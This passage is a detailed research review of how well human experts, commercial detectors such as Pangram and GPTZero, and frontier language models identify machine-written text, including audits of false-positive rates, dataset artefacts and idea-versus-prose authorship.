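### Readers who can recognise machine text

Most people are bad at recognising machine text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions with 50 to 52 percent accuracy. Professional experience with student writing is not enough to recognise machine text reliably. In a study cited in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57 percent of machine-written academic texts and 64 percent of human ones.

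Readers do not always find machine writing dull. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a poetry experiment in which readers correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or a machine 46.6 percent of the time, and rated the machine poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

Some people do much better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested readers on 300 non-fiction articles in five batches of 60. Half came from American publications such as *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each of these articles, a language model wrote another with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Readers did not see the titles and had to explain every verdict.

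Four people in the first group either did not use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They caught 57 percent of machine articles but also flagged about 52 percent of human ones, with an average confidence of about 4 out of 5. A fifth reader, who edited machine text every day, was almost always right.

The researchers then recruited ten more people with similar experience. Only four of them passed both a trial on five difficult articles and a test on the rest of the first batch. Frequent use of ChatGPT therefore does not guarantee skill at detection, despite the paper's title. The selection also inflates the experts' results on the first batch, but the other 240 articles were a fair test.

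The researchers designed the later batches to be harder. These included articles by Claude, GPT-4o articles that a model had paraphrased sentence by sentence, and articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. For the last batch, the researchers compiled the experts' clues into a guidebook and told o1-pro to avoid them, a process known as humanising.

A majority vote of the five experts classified 299 of the 300 articles correctly. It missed one machine-written article and wrongly flagged none of the 150 human ones. Individual experts were less reliable, detecting 59 to 97 percent of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagging 1 to 12 percent of the human ones.

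| Reader or detector | GPT-4o articles caught | Humanised o1-pro articles caught | All machine articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Pangram, version for humanised text | 100% | 97% | 99% | 3% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 47% | 84% | 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 23% | 73% | 2% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 7% | 67% | 1% |
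| RADAR | 67% | 0% | 15% | 2% |

The last two columns average the five equal batches. For GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT, these averages differ from the totals printed in the paper. All these detectors date from early 2025 or earlier. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which rely on word probabilities, caught every ordinary GPT-4o article but missed most of the humanised ones, which the experts still recognised.

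### The clues that readers gave

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer had GPT-4o sort the experts' explanations into categories. An explanation could mention several clues, and a clue could point to either a human or a machine author.

| Clue | Share of explanations | Typical sign of a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "not only … but also", or lists of exactly three things |
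| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | no mistakes |
| Originality | 23.7% | safe writing without surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22.3% | every source speaks in the same formal voice |
| Clarity | 19.5% | too much explanation |

Less common clues included uniform formatting, cheerful conclusions that summarised the article, and repeated names.

The originality category includes complaints that the writing was boring. Experts also cited originality as evidence of a human author, as when one reader attributed the phrase "catnip for a certain type of Reddit user" to a person. But about three-quarters of the explanations did not mention originality.

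These percentages show how often readers mentioned a clue, not how much it influenced them. A reader may sense that an article is machine-written and then look for reasons. To measure the influence of originality, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the other clues the same. The humanised batch came closest to such a test for vocabulary. Vocabulary was mentioned in 57.1 percent of correct explanations for ordinary o1-pro articles and 42.3 percent for humanised ones, yet the majority vote was still correct on every article, so the experts could evidently manage with other clues.

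Many of the clues depend on repetition across articles rather than dullness within one. For example, the names Emily or Sarah appeared in 63 percent of the GPT-4o articles and 70 percent of the Claude articles. Somebody who has read hundreds of machine articles will recognise a name like Dr Emily Carter as a clue, but a reader who saw only one article would have no reason to notice it.

The similarity between models also helps explain why experience with ChatGPT was useful for recognising Claude. Three experts unfamiliar with Claude each caught at least 96.7 percent of its articles. A fourth, who paid particular attention to vocabulary, caught 80 percent and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the human articles in that batch.

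When Desai and colleagues asked more recent language models to explain their verdicts, the explanations also matched known features of machine text.

### The clues that misled them

Inexperienced readers often treated any unusual or elaborate word as a sign of a machine, whereas the experts looked for particular words that models overuse. The inexperienced readers also flagged articles for their neutral tone, and thought people were more likely than machines to write grammatically, though the experts knew that human writing contains more mistakes.

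Vocabulary sometimes misled the experts as well. They cited it in 31 percent of their explanations for wrongly flagging human articles, typically because a journalist had used a word such as "crucial" or "delve". The three experts who missed the article about the hidden planet had looked mainly at vocabulary and sentence structure and found too little to object to.

A reader who can recognise articles by one generation of models may not recognise those by the next. One expert caught at least 86 percent of the machine articles in each of the first three batches, but then took the contractions and colloquialisms that o1-pro often used as signs of a human author. The expert caught 17 percent of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the humanised ones.

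### When unoriginality is evidence

If machine texts are less original on average, unoriginality is evidence of machine authorship, but its strength depends on who the human writers are. Suppose readers call 80 percent of machine essays unoriginal, but only 20 percent of articles by professional journalists. In an equal mixture of the two, 80 percent of the unoriginal texts would be machine-written. Now suppose the human texts are first-year students' essays on a set question, and readers call 70 percent of them unoriginal. In an equal mixture, only 53 percent of the unoriginal texts would be machine-written. A teacher who accused every student with an unoriginal essay would wrongly accuse 70 percent of those who wrote their own.

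The strongest results in this section come from comparisons with professional or published writing. Lu and colleagues used professional authors, *StoryScope* used published stories, and the expert readers judged articles from established publications. Even so, 52 percent of the published human stories explained their theme to the reader, a habit that *StoryScope* associates with machines. The difference between mach, and human writing may be smaller for amateurs. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) compared stories by GPT models and paid volunteers, and found that the weaker human stories were comparable to the machine ones in narrative quality.

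The experts' more specific clues might still help them tell dull student essays from ChatGPT's, because a dull student would not necessarily use the same names and stock phrases. But the experiment included no such essays, so it does not show how often these readers would wrongly accuse a dull writer of using AI.

To test the second objection directly, researchers could have readers rate human texts for originality, then check whether detectors gave the less original ones higher scores. They would have to leave out machine texts, because in a mixed set originality and detector scores could be correlated simply through their shared dependence on whether a human or a machine wrote the text. Two literature searches found no study that correlates detector scores with human ratings of originality or quality. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* correlates detector scores with surface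 features of academic abstracts that a program can count, not with readers' judgements.

University application essays provide some indirect evidence, because most applicants are not professional writers and they often answer the same questions. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT's release. Both had very low false-positive rates when only "AI" verdicts counted as flags, and higher rates when "mixed" verdicts counted too. If unoriginality alone were enough to trigger an "AI" verdict, the detectors should have given that verdict to many more of these essays. However, an average across all applicants cannot show whether the few false flags fell on the least original essays.

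## How a commercial detector is trained, and how far its test scores can be trusted

Smirnov's experiments suggest that a developer who wants to protect plain and formal writers has to collect their writing and train on it. The company Pangram Labs does this on a much larger scale than Smirnov did. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes the method. Emi and Spero work for the company, so they know how the detector was built, but the error rates they report need checking against outside tests.

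### Matched pairs

Pangram is a trained classifier. For the human half of its training data, the developers gathered about 28 million documents from 2021 or earlier, when machine text was still rare. Reviews account for 15 million of them and books for 7 million. The pool also contains 165,000 texts by learners of English, but only 23,000 pieces of student writing.

Emi and Spero produce the machine half by asking a language model for a "synthetic mirror" of each human text, meaning a counterpart on the same topic and of the same length. For a review, the prompt contains the name of the business, the star rating and the word count. For an essay, the model suggests a title for the student's text and then writes its own essay under that title. Some prompts include the opening sentences of the human text and ask the model to continue, which makes its style closer to the original.

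The developers also remove giveaway phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay about", because the classifier would otherwise learn to detect little else.

### Searching for human texts that the detector flags

Adding more pairs stopped improving accuracy at around 40,000 examples for each kind of writing, and even a million examples in total did not raise it above 98 percent. Emi and Spero think this is because most texts are easy to classify, so once the classifier gets nearly all of them right, training on more of them barely improves it.

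They therefore look for difficult texts, using a procedure known as hard negative mining:

1. Train a classifier on about 360,000 texts.
2. Run it on the large pool of human documents and collect up to 10,000 that it wrongly flags from each kind of writing, except student writing, of which the pool contains too few examples.
3. Generate a mirror for each of these documents.
4. Add the documents and their mirrors to the training data, train again, and repeat until the classifier stops improving.

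Emi and Spero measured the effect on about 4 million human-written documents that they had set aside and never searched. The false-positive rate on these fell from 2.29 to 0.02 percent. It fell from 5.34 to 0.05 percent for Wikipedia articles, and from 1.44 to 0.01 percent for texts by learners of English.

But the documents came from the same collections as the training data. Emi and Spero also tested a kind of writing that they had left out of training altogether, the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. There the false-positive rate was 0.8 percent, about 40 times the average for familiar kinds. (A table in the same report gives 0.00 percent for email, which may be the result after they added other Enron emails to the training data.)

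Emi and Spero also kept the 91 TOEFL essays from the 2023 study by Liang and colleagues out of training. Pangram flagged none of them, whereas the seven detectors tested in that study flagged 61 percent on average. With only 91 essays, Pangram's true rate on such essays could still be as high as about 3 percent. Pangram also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English and 0.09 percent of 5,600 essays by undergraduates in Asia, but Emi and Spero do not say whether they kept those two collections out of training.

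### Why this should weaken the reliance on generic prose

A classifier will use genericness as long as it helps separate human from machine texts in the training data. Suppose the data contain 1,000 human texts, of which 100 are generic, and 1,000 machine texts, of which 900 are generic. A classifier that flags every generic text is right 90 percent of the time, so learning anything else could raise its accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

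Suppose the search finds 800 more generic human texts that this classifier flags, and the developers add them along with 800 equally generic mirrors. The same rule is now right only 72 percent of the time, and after another round of the same size, 65 percent. To do better, the classifier has to find differences between generic texts by people and generic texts by machines.

The search also guards against the problem Smirnov had when training on more formal essays made his detector flag most essays by English learners. If Pangram begins to flag a new group of writers, their texts should turn up in the next search. But the search protects only groups whose writing the developers include, so it does not directly protect students, whose essays they left out.

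The method does not completely remove genericness from the data. The prompts control topic and length, but a model's restaurant review may still use more predictable words than the customer's review of the same length. Emi and Spero do not report how predictable the two texts in each pair are, so readers cannot tell from their figures how much the detector still relies on predictability. The method also helps the detector less with distinctive machine writing than with generic human writing, because it searches only for human texts that the detector misclassifies.

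### Graded scores for edited text

Many people use a language model to improve their own writing, and some detectors can only label the result human or machine. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that estimates how much a model has changed a text. Most of the team worked at Pangram Labs.

The researchers took human texts from before 2022 and had three language models edit them using 303 instructions, such as "Fix any mistakes" and "Make it more descriptive". They then measured how much each text had changed in two ways. The first measure is the share of short phrases in the edited version that have no phrase of similar meaning in the original. If 150 of 200 phrases have a match, the amount of editing is 0.25. Cutting sentences does not count as editing on this measure, because everything that remains still has a match. The second measure converts each whole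 version into a vector and compares the two.

To check the measures, Thai and colleagues asked three people with long experience of machine text which of two edited versions had been changed more. Each measure agreed with them moderately well, at 0.66 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

EditLens itself receives only the edited version. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into bands, estimates the probability that the text belongs in each, and averages the bands' values, weighted by those probabilities. With five bands at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the score would be 0.35. The best version used four bands. In an openly available version described in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a score below 0.16 counts as human, a score above 0.63 as machine-written,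 and anything between as edited.

On a test set with all three kinds of text, EditLens separated purely human texts from the rest with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for Pangram's detector at the time. That detector's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, even for texts that a model had only polished, while EditLens's scores rose gradually with the amount of polishing.

A score that rises with heavier polishing does not by itself show that EditLens recognises a machine's work, because the polishing probably also makes the text more generic. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint* found that "notably" was 27 times as common in machine-edited text as in human text, and "additionally" 6 times as common, but a person taught to write that way uses the same words. Comparing EditLens's scores for edits of similar size by people and by models would separate the two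 explanations.

The grades also affect what a flag means. According to Pangram's documentation for version 3.1, the label "fully AI-generated" can apply to a text that a person drafted and a model then substantially rewrote. A student who wrote the first draft herself could therefore receive this label, and it would be correct by Pangram's definition.

### The company's error rates and its advice

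*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041 percent, or about one human text in 24,000, for the version released in July 2026. The detector missed 0.34 percent of machine texts, and its AUROC was 0.9916.

These three figures cannot all come from the same scores on the same texts. If 99.66 percent of machine texts score above the threshold and 99.996 percent of human texts score below it, then the AUROC, which is the chance that a random machine text outscores a random human text, must be at least 0.9965. The reported AUROC is lower, so it presumably comes from a harder test set, on which the error rates must also have been worse.

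The company's figures also vary with the test in other ways. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 0.04 percent and a miss rate of 0.14 percent for version 3.3. Pangram reports that the detector wrongly flags 0.01 percent of 62,971 academic texts in English, or about six. The company also says it adjusts the detector's scores to avoid false positives, which should make the detector miss more machine text. *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) points out that the main figures for Pangram 4 are for long English texts in complete sentences. By the company's own count, the detector missed 5.3 percent of machine text in Urdu.

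Pangram advises customers to use version 3.3 on long passages of connected prose. It warns that false positives are more likely in lists, instructions, technical manuals, tables of contents, reference sections, dense mathematics and text written from a template. Kharisma lists several of these as outside the scope of Pangram 4, along with any text under 50 words.

The company tells customers not to scan writing that follows a template, and so concedes part of the claim that detectors flag generic writing. A person and a program that fill in the same template will produce nearly the same words, so the total variation distance between their texts is small and no detector can do well. If the company's tests also leave out this material, a school that scans laboratory reports or reference lists should expect a higher false positive rate than the published one.

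### The audit by Jabarian and Imas

The most detailed outside test is the 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago who declared no financial interest in the result. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from old novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each human passage, four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote one of similar length on the same topic. Jabarian and Imas then ran all the passages through Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and RoBERTa, the old open-source classifier that flagged many Amazon reviews whether a person or a model wrote them.

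The table shows how often each commercial detector wrongly flagged human text.

| Kind of text | Average length in words | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.75% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| News articles | 460 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0% | 0.25% | 0.45% |

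Errors were more common in short texts, as the theory of Chakraborty and colleagues predicts, although genre also varied with length. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9 percent of Amazon reviews and 2.5 percent of restaurant reviews under 50 words as AI-written. It also missed 22 percent of the very short news articles by Claude Opus 4, but that was probably only two articles out of nine, because all the rates in that group are multiples of one-ninth.

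The table shows the best case for every detector, because Jabarian and Imas chose a separate threshold for each detector and genre to maximise the gap between detection rate and false-positive rate on the audit's own texts. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and almost 1 for novels. A user cannot tune a detector this way without already knowing who wrote the texts.

The results with a single threshold of 0.5 are more realistic:

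| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed, by generator |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.25–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

Pangram's measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15 percent for similar texts. The gap between how often it flagged machine texts and how often it flagged human texts implies that the total variation distance between the two groups in the audit was at least about 0.97, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The audit therefore contradicts the claim that there is nothing to detect.

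Two details count against the idea that Pangram merely flags generic prose. Résumés are among the most formulaic things people write, yet Pangram flagged none of the 192. In every genre, the machine texts also had a more varied vocabulary, measured by the share of different words, than the human ones. A detector that treated a narrow vocabulary as a sign of machine authorship, as the detectors of 2023 seem to have done, would have ranked the human texts as more machine-like. But vocabulary is only one aspect of genericness, and the audit did not measure perplexity.

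Jabarian and Imas also passed the machine texts through StealthGPT, a service that rewrites text to avoid detection. Pangram missed at most 5 percent of the rewritten texts, while GPTZero missed between 26 and 77 percent, depending on the genre and generator.

### Choosing a tolerable false-positive rate first

A score of 0.9 from one detector does not mean the same as 0.9 from another, so comparing detectors at the same threshold can mislead. The economists Jabarian and Imas propose that users first decide what share of human text they will accept being falsely flagged, a limit they call a policy cap. A university might set the cap at 0.5 percent of human essays. It would then set each detector's threshold as low as the cap allows and compare how much machine text the detectors miss.

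The August 2025 version of the audit by Jabarian and Imas gives these results:

| Detector | Machine texts missed at a 0.5% cap | Machine texts missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero gave about 14 of the 1,992 human passages a score near the maximum, and the stricter cap of 0.5 percent allows only nine false flags. No threshold could separate those 14 from the machine texts, so GPTZero could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. This result doesn't mean that the detector suddenly became useless at the stricter cap.

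A cap holds only for texts like those used to set the threshold. The audit contains no student essays or academic papers, so a university would have to repeat the exercise on its own students' work.

### Tests by other researchers in 2026

Researchers have since tested newer versions of Pangram on much larger collections of human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period when machine text should have been rare. It flagged two pages, or 0.01 percent, which is close enough to the company's figure of 0.0041 percent that chance could explain the difference. An openly available detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, about 8 percent.

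Academic abstracts are a harder test for a detector that tends to mistake formal prose for machine text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) ran 5,000 human-written abstracts through Pangram 3.3.2, which flagged one. Smirnov's main detector had flagged 7 percent of scientific papers at a threshold that caught 90 percent of familiar machine text. If Pangram relied on formality or predictability to a similar extent, it should have flagged hundreds of these abstracts.

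This result also helps to interpret *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, in which Pangram flagged 14.9 percent of abstracts of unknown origin from 2023 to 2025. The two collections and detector versions differ, but if the false-positive rate was also near 0.02 percent, nearly all of the flagged abstracts involved some use of AI.

Pangram did much worse at catching machine text in the same 5,000-abstract study. When language models rewrote human abstracts, it labelled between 26.5 percent (in the social sciences) and 45.2 percent (in the health sciences) of them as fully human. Rewritten abstracts keep a person's content and perhaps some of the wording, so they are harder to recognise than texts written entirely by a model, but researchers who use chatbots often use them this way. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that Pangram 4 missed 29 percent of machine-written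 benchmark texts in languages other than English.

Smaller tests add less evidence. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 machine texts, but the human texts came from RAID, a public benchmark, and Pangram warns that developers can easily train on public benchmarks. Pangram 4.1 also had no false positives in *Frontier models need only one text*. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as flags, so users who do the same will make many more false accusations.

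Across the tests, recent versions of Pangram rarely flagged the kinds of human prose included. But Pangram's miss rate ranged from well under 1 percent to almost half, depending on how people used AI to write.

### Scores that come from how a dataset was put together

High benchmark scores can also come from the way researchers collected the texts. They usually copy the human texts from websites or PDF files and get the machine texts directly from a language model. If the copying leaves traces in the human texts, a detector can use those traces to tell the two groups apart.

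Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, looked for such traces in ten collections of scientific writing. They described each text by 27 superficial features, such as average word length and the frequency of line breaks, capital letters or particular punctuation marks. None of them recorded which words the text contained. A simple formula fitted to these numbers scored between 0.833 and 0.997 on macro-F1, where 1 is perfect. On three collections of abstracts from a preprint server, it beat all the detectors they compared it with.

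The human abstracts in those collections had kept the line breaks of their source files, so a typical line was 76 characters long. The machine abstracts were mostly unbroken blocks. In two of the collections, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2 percent of the machine ones. In one of those two, labelling a text human if it contained a double space was right 99 percent of the time. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave all the abstracts the same layout, the formula's score fell to about 0.74.

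Layout made almost no difference in the other seven collections. In three of them, formatting features could hardly separate human from machine text, yet a classifier based on words scored at least 0.99. People and machines wrote differently in those three, with average word length among the main differences, so dataset artefacts do not explain all high scores.

### Changing the line breaks without changing the words

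A benchmark may contain a giveaway that a detector doesn't use. To test whether detectors use layout, Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the layout of machine texts to resemble that of the human texts in the same collection, without changing any words or numbers. As a control, they gave the texts a new layout typical of machine texts. If a detector's verdict changes under the human layout but not under the control, the detector must be responding to the layout.

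They tested three older, openly available detectors. Layout had the largest effect on a classifier trained on HC3, the collection of human and ChatGPT answers that Smirnov also used. On the three sets of preprint abstracts, the human layout reversed 42 to 58 percent of this classifier's correct verdicts on machine texts, after subtracting the reversals in the control. (The paper's abstract gives 20 to 27 percent, but in the results this is an average fall of 0.20 to 0.27 in the detector's score across all machine texts.) The classifier had recognised fewer than half of the machine abstracts to begin with. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector was less sensitive to layout, and RADAR was hardly affected.

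In one collection, the machine texts had line breaks and the human texts did not. Giving machine texts the layout of other machine texts reversed 42 percent of the HC3 detector's correct verdicts, while giving them the layout of human texts reversed 8 percent. The detector evidently treats line breaks as a sign of a human author, even when they come from machine texts. It may have learned to associate untidy spacing with human authors because many human answers in HC3 contain stray spaces.

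Removing the untidy layout from human texts changed at most 2 percent of correct verdicts for any of the three detectors. Layout cues therefore help machine text avoid detection by these detectors, but rarely cause them to flag human text as machine-written.

Training on such data does more damage. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained a classifier on each set of preprint abstracts, and it scored at least 0.995 on new abstracts from the same set. But it had learned to detect line breaks, and on four collections without the layout difference it scored 0.333, the same as a classifier that always gives one answer. When they standardised the layout before training, the average score on those four collections rose to 0.652. Another classifier, which discards line breaks when it divides text into tokens and so could not learn to use them, scored only 0.69 to 0.77 on the preprint abstracts. A ranking of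 detectors on these benchmarks would therefore partly reflect how each detector handles whitespace.

### Which results are exposed

The audit by Jabarian and Imas is open to this objection, because a detector could sort some of its examples correctly without judging the prose. They matched human and machine texts for length, vocabulary and readability, but they do not describe matching the layout. A human news article printed in their appendix lacks spaces after several full stops, probably because someone joined its paragraphs together. Some of the old novels have no full stops at all. One of the machine texts in the appendix is a refusal by Claude Sonnet 4 to make jokes about people with dwarfism.

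Artefacts probably don't explain the whole result. RoBERTa, the GPT-2 detector that Voznyuk and Grabovoy found to be somewhat sensitive to layout, did poorly on the audit's texts, so it could not use any artefacts they contained. Repeating the audit with a standardised layout would test this directly, but nobody has done so.

The audit may also overlap with Pangram's training data. Jabarian and Imas took 1,300 of their 1,992 human passages from Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Emi and Spero used the same three sources for their own benchmark, and their training pool contains millions of reviews and books. If Pangram was trained on some of the audit's passages, labelled "human", its false-positive rate on them would be too low. The audit's news articles, blog posts and résumés are less likely to overlap with the training data, and Pangram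 did just as well on them.

For their benchmark, Emi and Spero standardised spaces and quotation marks and removed emojis so that no detector could rely on formatting, and Pangram was still about 99 percent accurate. However, they describe this cleaning in a passage about the machine texts and don't explicitly say that they cleaned the human texts too. If they cleaned only the machine texts, detectors could have used the difference in formatting to tell the two apart.

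The tests on web pages and abstracts are safer evidence about false positives because they count mistakes on human texts alone, so differences between human and machine samples cannot distort the count. The results could still be too favourable if Pangram, like the HC3 detector, treats leftover web page layout as a sign of human authorship. A student's own writing, pasted into a form as clean text, would then be more likely to be wrongly flagged than the web pages were. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the company's documentation for Pangram 4.1 warns of possible errors from layout traces left when text is extracted from PDF files.

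But a clean layout is probably not what makes Pangram flag a text. Unedited language model output normally has a clean layout, yet Pangram left more than a quarter of the rewritten abstracts in every field unflagged.

Layout also doesn't easily explain the central result of the 2023 study of English learners, because editing by ChatGPT led detectors to flag one set of essays less often and the other more often.

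### Kinds of writing the detector has not met

Detectors can still misjudge unfamiliar human writing after the layout is standardised. The Russian study *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* left one generator or one genre at a time out of a detector's training data. When trained without texts by OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek models, the detector wrongly flagged about 3 percent of human texts in the test. When trained without texts written to attract search engines, it wrongly flagged 31 percent of human texts in that genre, and 52 percent of those in a formal style.

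The detector handled text from a new AI model much better than a new genre of human writing, and it wrongly flagged formal writers most often when the genre was new. Smirnov found a similar pattern in English. Human texts that the researchers had marked as cleaned were flagged less often, at 6.6 percent in the unfamiliar genre, so tidiness does not seem to have caused the false positives.

Pangram's developers try to avoid such failures by making their pool of human writing as broad as possible, and the 0.8 percent for Enron emails suggests that a broad pool helps even with a genre missing from it. But web pages and abstracts, which also have low rates, are common kinds of writing that the pool contains in large numbers. Users cannot rely on the published rate for kinds of writing that the pool lacks, such as the handwritten compositions of Kenyan schoolchildren.

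## Frontier models asked who wrote a text

Pangram depends on human writing that its developers collected and labelled. A general language model asked for a verdict has no such collection, although its developers trained it on much of the web. Desai and colleagues studied these models in December 2026, supplying one text at a time with no web search, other tools, writing samples or list of candidates. They asked whether a person or a machine wrote the text, which company's model wrote it, or which person wrote it. Naming a company or a person takes more than noticing that a text is dull, so those answers test the sceptical claims in a way that ordinary accuracy figures cannot.

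### Human or machine

Ten models judged 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. People wrote 11,689 of the documents without help, and language models wrote 16,149. In another 8,539, a model wrote up, rewrote or polished a person's content. The remaining 50 were stories that people wrote from a model's ideas.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97.3 percent of the fully machine-written texts, and Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7 percent. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one and Pangram none. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each caught nearly 99 percent of the machine texts and wrongly flagged about ten human ones. These false-positive counts are too small to rank the best detectors. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.03 percent would flag nothing in about one of every 18 samples this size.

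The corpus contains 657 essays by learners of English, the kind of writing that detectors often flagged as machine-written in 2023. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged at most one of them, if all 657 were among the 9,687 documents, as their language suggests.

Cheaper models did worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wrongly flagged 18 percent of all the human documents as AI-written, so a teacher who pastes an essay into a free chatbot can't count on the accuracy of the best models.

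The near-zero rates also depend on which human documents are counted. Desai and colleagues excluded 2,002 of them from the false-positive test, including all those not in English, because they suspected that machine translation or machine-written summaries had contaminated some of the collections. Over all 11,689 human documents, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.3 percent and Pangram 0.1 percent, so nearly all of their flags were on the excluded documents. Some of those flags may have been correct. But with the final prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol had a false-positive rate of 3.3 percent on a sample of about 5,500 documents used to develop the prompt, compared with 0.1 percent on the filtered set.

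A model may also recognise human passages in public datasets from its training data. One of the 24 datasets, from the research organisation Epoch AI, took its human passages from archived web pages and papers published before 2022, by authors with a lot of freely available work. To check whether familiarity explained the results, Desai and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 stories published after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the prose correctly 98.7 percent of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 96.5 percent, slightly below their results on older fiction.

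Dates in a text could also reveal who wrote it, since a document from 2015 cannot be a chatbot's work. This argument appeared in 9.5 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations of fully human texts. The researchers changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026, and the verdicts of the three leading models they tested changed no more often than when they ran the same prompt twice. Dates evidently had little effect on the verdicts, although they appeared in the explanations.

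A test on recent news is harder to interpret because the researchers did not know who had written the 1,000 American articles they collected from 10 and 11 November 2026, so they used Pangram's verdicts as the reference. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5 percent of the 812 articles that Pangram classified as human, and other frontier models flagged up to 5 percent. Gemini did not flag about a fifth of the 188 articles that Pangram classified as machine-written. These figures measure agreement with Pangram, so they don't show which detector was right when the two disagreed.

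When a model had written up or edited human content, the leading models recognised the prose as a machine's only 81 to 83 percent of the time. This is partly because the benchmark counts any text that has passed through a language model as machine prose, and the lightest edits in one dataset changed only about 2 percent of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only after heavier editing, so Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on these documents. The main comparison with Pangram therefore leaves out one of the most common ways people use chatbots.

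Bradley Emi of Pangram Labs is one of the study's twelve authors, and Pangram gave the project free credits. Another author works at Google DeepMind. But the main finding does not obviously help Pangram sell its product. At standard prices, checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram, for similar accuracy.

### When the ideas and the words have different authors

People who say that detectors punish unoriginal writing often mean unoriginal content, as when a student makes the same points as everybody else. Testing this requires texts whose ideas come from one author and whose words come from another, which Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) created in *IdeaLens*. They define a text's ideas as what its author decided to say, including the claims, the events and their order.

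GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 50 stories of about 500 words, and the researchers reduced each to an outline. Seventeen computer science students and academics then wrote new stories from the outlines without seeing the originals.

Most leading detectors tested by Desai and colleagues classified the prose as human. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and two Gemini 4 models did so for all 50 stories, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Pangram 4.1 did so for 48. But Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas in 49 of the stories to a machine. In a story about a lantern and a firefly, it attributed 90 percent of the ideas to a machine, citing stock choices and an explicit moral, but only 10 percent of the prose, because of slips such as "mistook greatness with size".

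Rajendhran and colleagues also tested the reverse combination. They extracted plans from web documents written by people and had a language model write new documents from those plans. The most detailed prompts contained a full outline and told the model to add nothing. Pangram 4 still flagged 92.4 percent of the resulting texts, although a person had supplied the content. If it responded mainly to unoriginal ideas, it should have flagged many fewer of them.

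IdeaLens is a detector that classifies documents by their ideas alone. A language model turns each document into a list of short descriptions, each tagged with its role, such as "evidence" or "rebuttal". For training, another model rewords the list so that less than 1 percent of its five-word sequences also occur in the document. The researchers trained IdeaLens on about 842,000 of these reworded lists, using Pangram's verdicts on the original documents as labels. They trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents with the same labels, so any difference between the two detectors must come from their inputs.

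ProseLens flagged none of the 50 stories by people, while IdeaLens flagged 68 percent of them. The table compares IdeaLens with Pangram 4 on all four combinations. The story figures come from that one collection, and the others are averages over 12 or 19 sets of documents.

| Ideas | Prose | Flagged by Pangram 4 | Flagged by IdeaLens |
|---|---|---|---|
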